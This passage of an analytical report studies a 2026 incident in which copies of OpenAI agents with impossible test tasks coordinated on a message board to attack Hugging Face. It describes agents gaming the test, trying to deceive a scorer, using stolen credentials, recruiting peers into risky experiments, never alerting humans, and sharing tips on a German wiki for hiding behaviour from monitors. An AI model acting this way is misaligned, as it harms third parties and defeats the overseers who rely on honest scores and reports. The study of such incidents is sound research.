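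Nearly all of the board's users ran on one of two models. A search of the records for agents that used the board found 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the agents in the attack, the split was about 95 to 5 per cent. Sol's agents therefore made up about a tenth of the board's users but only a twentieth of the attackers, from which we calculated rough rates of joining:

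| Model | Agents that used the board | Agents in the attack | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 1,074 | about 665 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 122 | about 35 | 29% |

The weights may explain this gap, but Sol's agents could also have started at different times or had less time to run. We don't know how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so we can't tell which model's agents were more likely to find the board.

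Most agents on the board had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw. Agents with such tasks searched widely for another way to pass, and some came across the board. But not all agents with impossible tasks used it. If 30 per cent of 20,000 agents had one, that makes 6,000, five times as many as used the board.

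The agents also differed in what they had read. Early on, agents on the board found a shortcut to the answers. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had seen its answer before earning it, though OpenAI had set up no such check. They called such an agent "poisoned". Two agents with the same weights and task could therefore differ by one line of text, and one would protect its chance of passing while the other thought it had little left to lose. Some agents deliberately tried to keep newcomers from being poisoned by warning them not to look at their answers.

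### How copies took on different jobs

Most agents named themselves after their tasks. Task numbers let agents tell each other apart, as serial numbers do in leader election, except when several agents had the same task. Agents with the same task called each other exact duplicates, sometimes formed teams, and needed a further label. For example, three agents on task 23619 added the letters B, E and F. One agent confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published a key for this by the end of 13 July.

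The board's founder and its first main coordinator were exact duplicates. The founder, PHASEONE10841, opened the board with a request for help. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task introduced itself as PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the end of its name). The newcomer could run for much longer, and the founder cited this in its written reasoning as why it should hand over its notes and let the newcomer continue the research.

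PHASEONE[big] then directed work by hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on the first day and fell to about 5 per cent as other coordinators appeared. An equal share for each of the 1,200 agents would have been less than 0.1 per cent. It also influenced agents it never contacted, because the agents it gave work to passed on parts of that work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

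Differences in budget (how long OpenAI let each agent run) and arrival time are enough to explain why one duplicate took over from the other, without any difference in personality. But they don't explain why this agent became the coordinator when others also had large budgets. Its random draws may have made it the first to start giving out work, and it could then have kept the role because others already knew its name.

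The coordinator role also moved between agents. JAN183411 became a coordinator after making a breakthrough in the attack. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. By then, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. On 13 July, when the board was much quieter, an agent called CDA23 was coordinating those that remained. We wouldn't expect the group to find replacements so easily if coordinating required a rare disposition.

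Some roles were risky. PHASEONE[big] told several long-running agents to recruit others for experiments that could make the volunteers fail their own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents with little time left and could be insistent. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another replied that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, though the investigators aren't sure it did.

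The recruiters selected agents by their state, and an agent's willingness could change with its state. Agent 49903 had proposed one type of risky experiment, which several others tried. When its own run was about to end, it prepared a version of the experiment, decided that the danger to its task outweighed what the group would learn, and removed it minutes before submitting its work.

### How the group converged

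Although the agents had different jobs, nearly all of them made the same choice about the attack. When it began, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation had been about 20 per cent until one agent's first success showed that the attack could work.

Whether this population was behaviourally homogeneous depends on what we record. If we record only whether each agent joined, two agents picked at random from the 533 match at least 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If we record which part of the attack each agent worked on, the agents differ much more, because they often specialised.

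Few of them seem to have joined because another agent told them to. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour listed every reason that appeared in their written reasoning:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
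| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but the most common reason fits the rest of the record. The agents wanted to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, because they had read a published paper about the test and misjudged how OpenAI would apply it. Like the news item that makes a thousand copies fail on the same day, the paper led agents with different tasks and start times to the same false belief.

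Agents were also influenced by their peers' example, as subjects are in conformity experiments. One agent noted that the attack was outside its scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Sharing a model may also have helped the agents cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggest that similar models working on similar tasks share enough context to make this possible. Copies also had the same ideas independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently reinvented the mailbox, and others copied it. As in the naming game, the idea became a convention only when enough agents used it.

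### Agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. According to their paraphrase of its reasoning, it worked out that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account, had uploaded malicious files and might be looking for hidden records. The agent called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it.

The report doesn't identify this agent's model or task. Since about nine in ten of the board's users ran on the internal model, the agent probably had the same weights as most of the attackers. The same weights can lead one agent to join and another to refuse, just as about one in six replays of Mythos 5 went differently from the rest. The refusal may also have depended on how the agent came across the attack. It saw another agent doing something wrong, whereas many of the agents that joined described a team or collective they could help. Nobody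 has tested whether more agents would have refused if the messages on the board had described the attack differently.

Other agents accepted the attack but refused particular steps. One wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. According to its reasoning, the veto came from 38148C, which seems to be the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and achieved the attack's first success. If so, we can't sort the population into scrupulous and unscrupulous agents, because one of the most important attackers also enforced an ethical limit.

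No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier message board that the company's agents began in May, during training. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that held it, which erased all the messages. Two days later, agents were exchanging messages again. About five hours after that, the main board's founder started it without knowing that another already existed.

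In the opinion experiments with agents that have no memory, resetting the shared list should free a stuck group. Here the behaviour came back after the operator erased the record, so its cause must have included something that survived, such as the weights, the impossible tasks or the shared service. The weights are a plausible candidate because OpenAI reports that the internal model's agents had been trained while the earlier board existed. They may have learned that it was worth looking for a board.

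The agents had probably also learned to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which could explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions. OpenAI says it usually intends to keep agents apart but in some cases lets them delegate work and communicate. In interviews cited by the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

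If Brown is right, we shouldn't expect every population of copies to organise itself like this. Copies of a model that never had such training might have found the board and ignored it. The investigators couldn't determine how much the training contributed, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Training to collaborate doesn't explain why the agents collaborated on an attack. They may have done so partly because they were already inclined to break rules when a task was blocked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, including a tendency to probe the environment. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file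 it needed. In July, agents generally found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

This makes the attack a poor example of agents that behave well alone and badly together. The board let the agents share discoveries and run experiments that none could have run alone. It may also have drawn in agents that would never have attacked Hugging Face by themselves, but we have no measurement of what each would have done without it.

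### Why the causes are hard to separate

To find out what made agents join, we would want to vary the model, the task, the start time and the messages an agent read one at a time, but in July they varied together. An agent that started on 11 July found a board full of tools, conventions and excited reports, while one that started on 8 July found almost nothing. If the two behaved differently, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the messages, the tasks or the time they had left.

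There is also no comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, so they don't include the many thousands of agents that never used it. The record of agents that did use the board is nearly complete, though. Investigators took 100 messages from it at random, searched for the agents that had written them, and found a likely author for 99.

The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The formula for correlated copies tells us how many independent agents would give as precise an estimate as n correlated ones:

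m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 533, m is about 10 if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5. The 533 agents read the same board in the same week, so their decisions were surely correlated, but we can't measure how strongly from a single week. If the first success had come a day later, after the mass shutdown, far fewer agents might have joined.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. These agents made errors, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of their write-ups didn't make clear that an obviously deceptive act was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and Goel and colleagues found that models favour answers from similar models, which is a reason to be cautious about Sol's analysis. The investigators couldn't rule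 out that Sol had misled them. These doubts matter more for conclusions about the motives of the agents in the attack than for simple counts, such as how many transcripts came from each model.

Researchers could separate some of the causes by restarting copies from the moment before they found the board, showing some of them the real messages and others an empty board, and counting how many in each group attacked. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed the AISI incident with several models. But the investigators had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

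### Messages on a German wiki

Fortune (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents had already been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits there over roughly two months. Including other sites, there were about 18,000 posts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

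These agents had to look up facts on the web and answer a series of timed questions. Many had questions that another agent had already answered, so they could save each other work, as the exact duplicates could. They seem to have been told different dates, and they often made a name by combining a date with a word from their task. The date therefore helped copies tell each other apart, though it might have seemed irrelevant to the task.

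The wiki suggests that the July board wasn't a one-off, since agents doing a different kind of task built something similar elsewhere. The two cases aren't fully independent, because the agents came from the same company and their models may have had similar training. However, Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

Outsiders can read what the agents posted on the wiki, but not their prompts or reasoning, and they can't tell from the posts whether all the agents had the same weights or how many read the messages and decided not to use them. They know even less about agents on other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of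 a few posts that nobody has linked to a company, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Moltbook, where owners configure the agents

On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, agents differ by design. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) says the agents share an open-source framework, OpenClaw, but can run on different models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Each owner can also give an agent a memory and write files that set its personality and instructions. These files stay on private computers, where researchers can't read them.

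Researchers therefore know little about the mix of models. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude, Gemini, Llama and "OpenClaw-wrapper variants" as the main kinds of agent on the site. The last name refers to the software around a model, not the model itself. The list also gives no proportions, so we can't tell from it how many agents have the same weights.

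Moltbook's agents became more alike in some ways, even though they had different owners and models. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. Their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and even less as they interacted more. They adopted the norms of the community they were posting in and objected when others broke them. After getting many upvotes on a post, agents posted more and moved further from their personas. This resembles persona collapse in laboratory tests, except that here the agents' surroundings seem to have pulled them away from their personas. The study only observed the agents, though, and an owner could have rewritten an agent's files at any time.

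Agreement on Moltbook may not last. Lin and colleagues measured how much the use of each word changed from week to week, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.23 on Moltbook and 0.12 on Reddit, a similar site for people, and the gap remained after they controlled for the mix of model families. Words could spread widely even as their use kept shifting. More than 521 agents used "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the site. Lin and colleagues suggest that word use keeps shifting because conversations on the site don't change the models' weights, so the community has no lasting memory. But the community may have some lasting memory, because owners can give their agents memory files and old posts remain on the site.

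Human influence makes Moltbook harder to interpret than OpenAI's test. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns, and that an owner can configure an agent to manipulate others. A harmful post may therefore reveal more about the owner than about the model. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that Moltbook shares many statistical patterns with human communities, but notes continuing debate over how many of its users are agents.

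Researchers can avoid part of this problem by putting their own agents on Moltbook. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did so with thirteen agents, varying the personality file, the model or the operating rules one at a time. All thirteen had the same schedule of instructions for using the site, and none could rewrite its own personality file. This separates the causes that were mixed together in the Hugging Face attack. But the agents still read different posts, and with so few of them, one unusual conversation could be mistaken for the effect of a personality.
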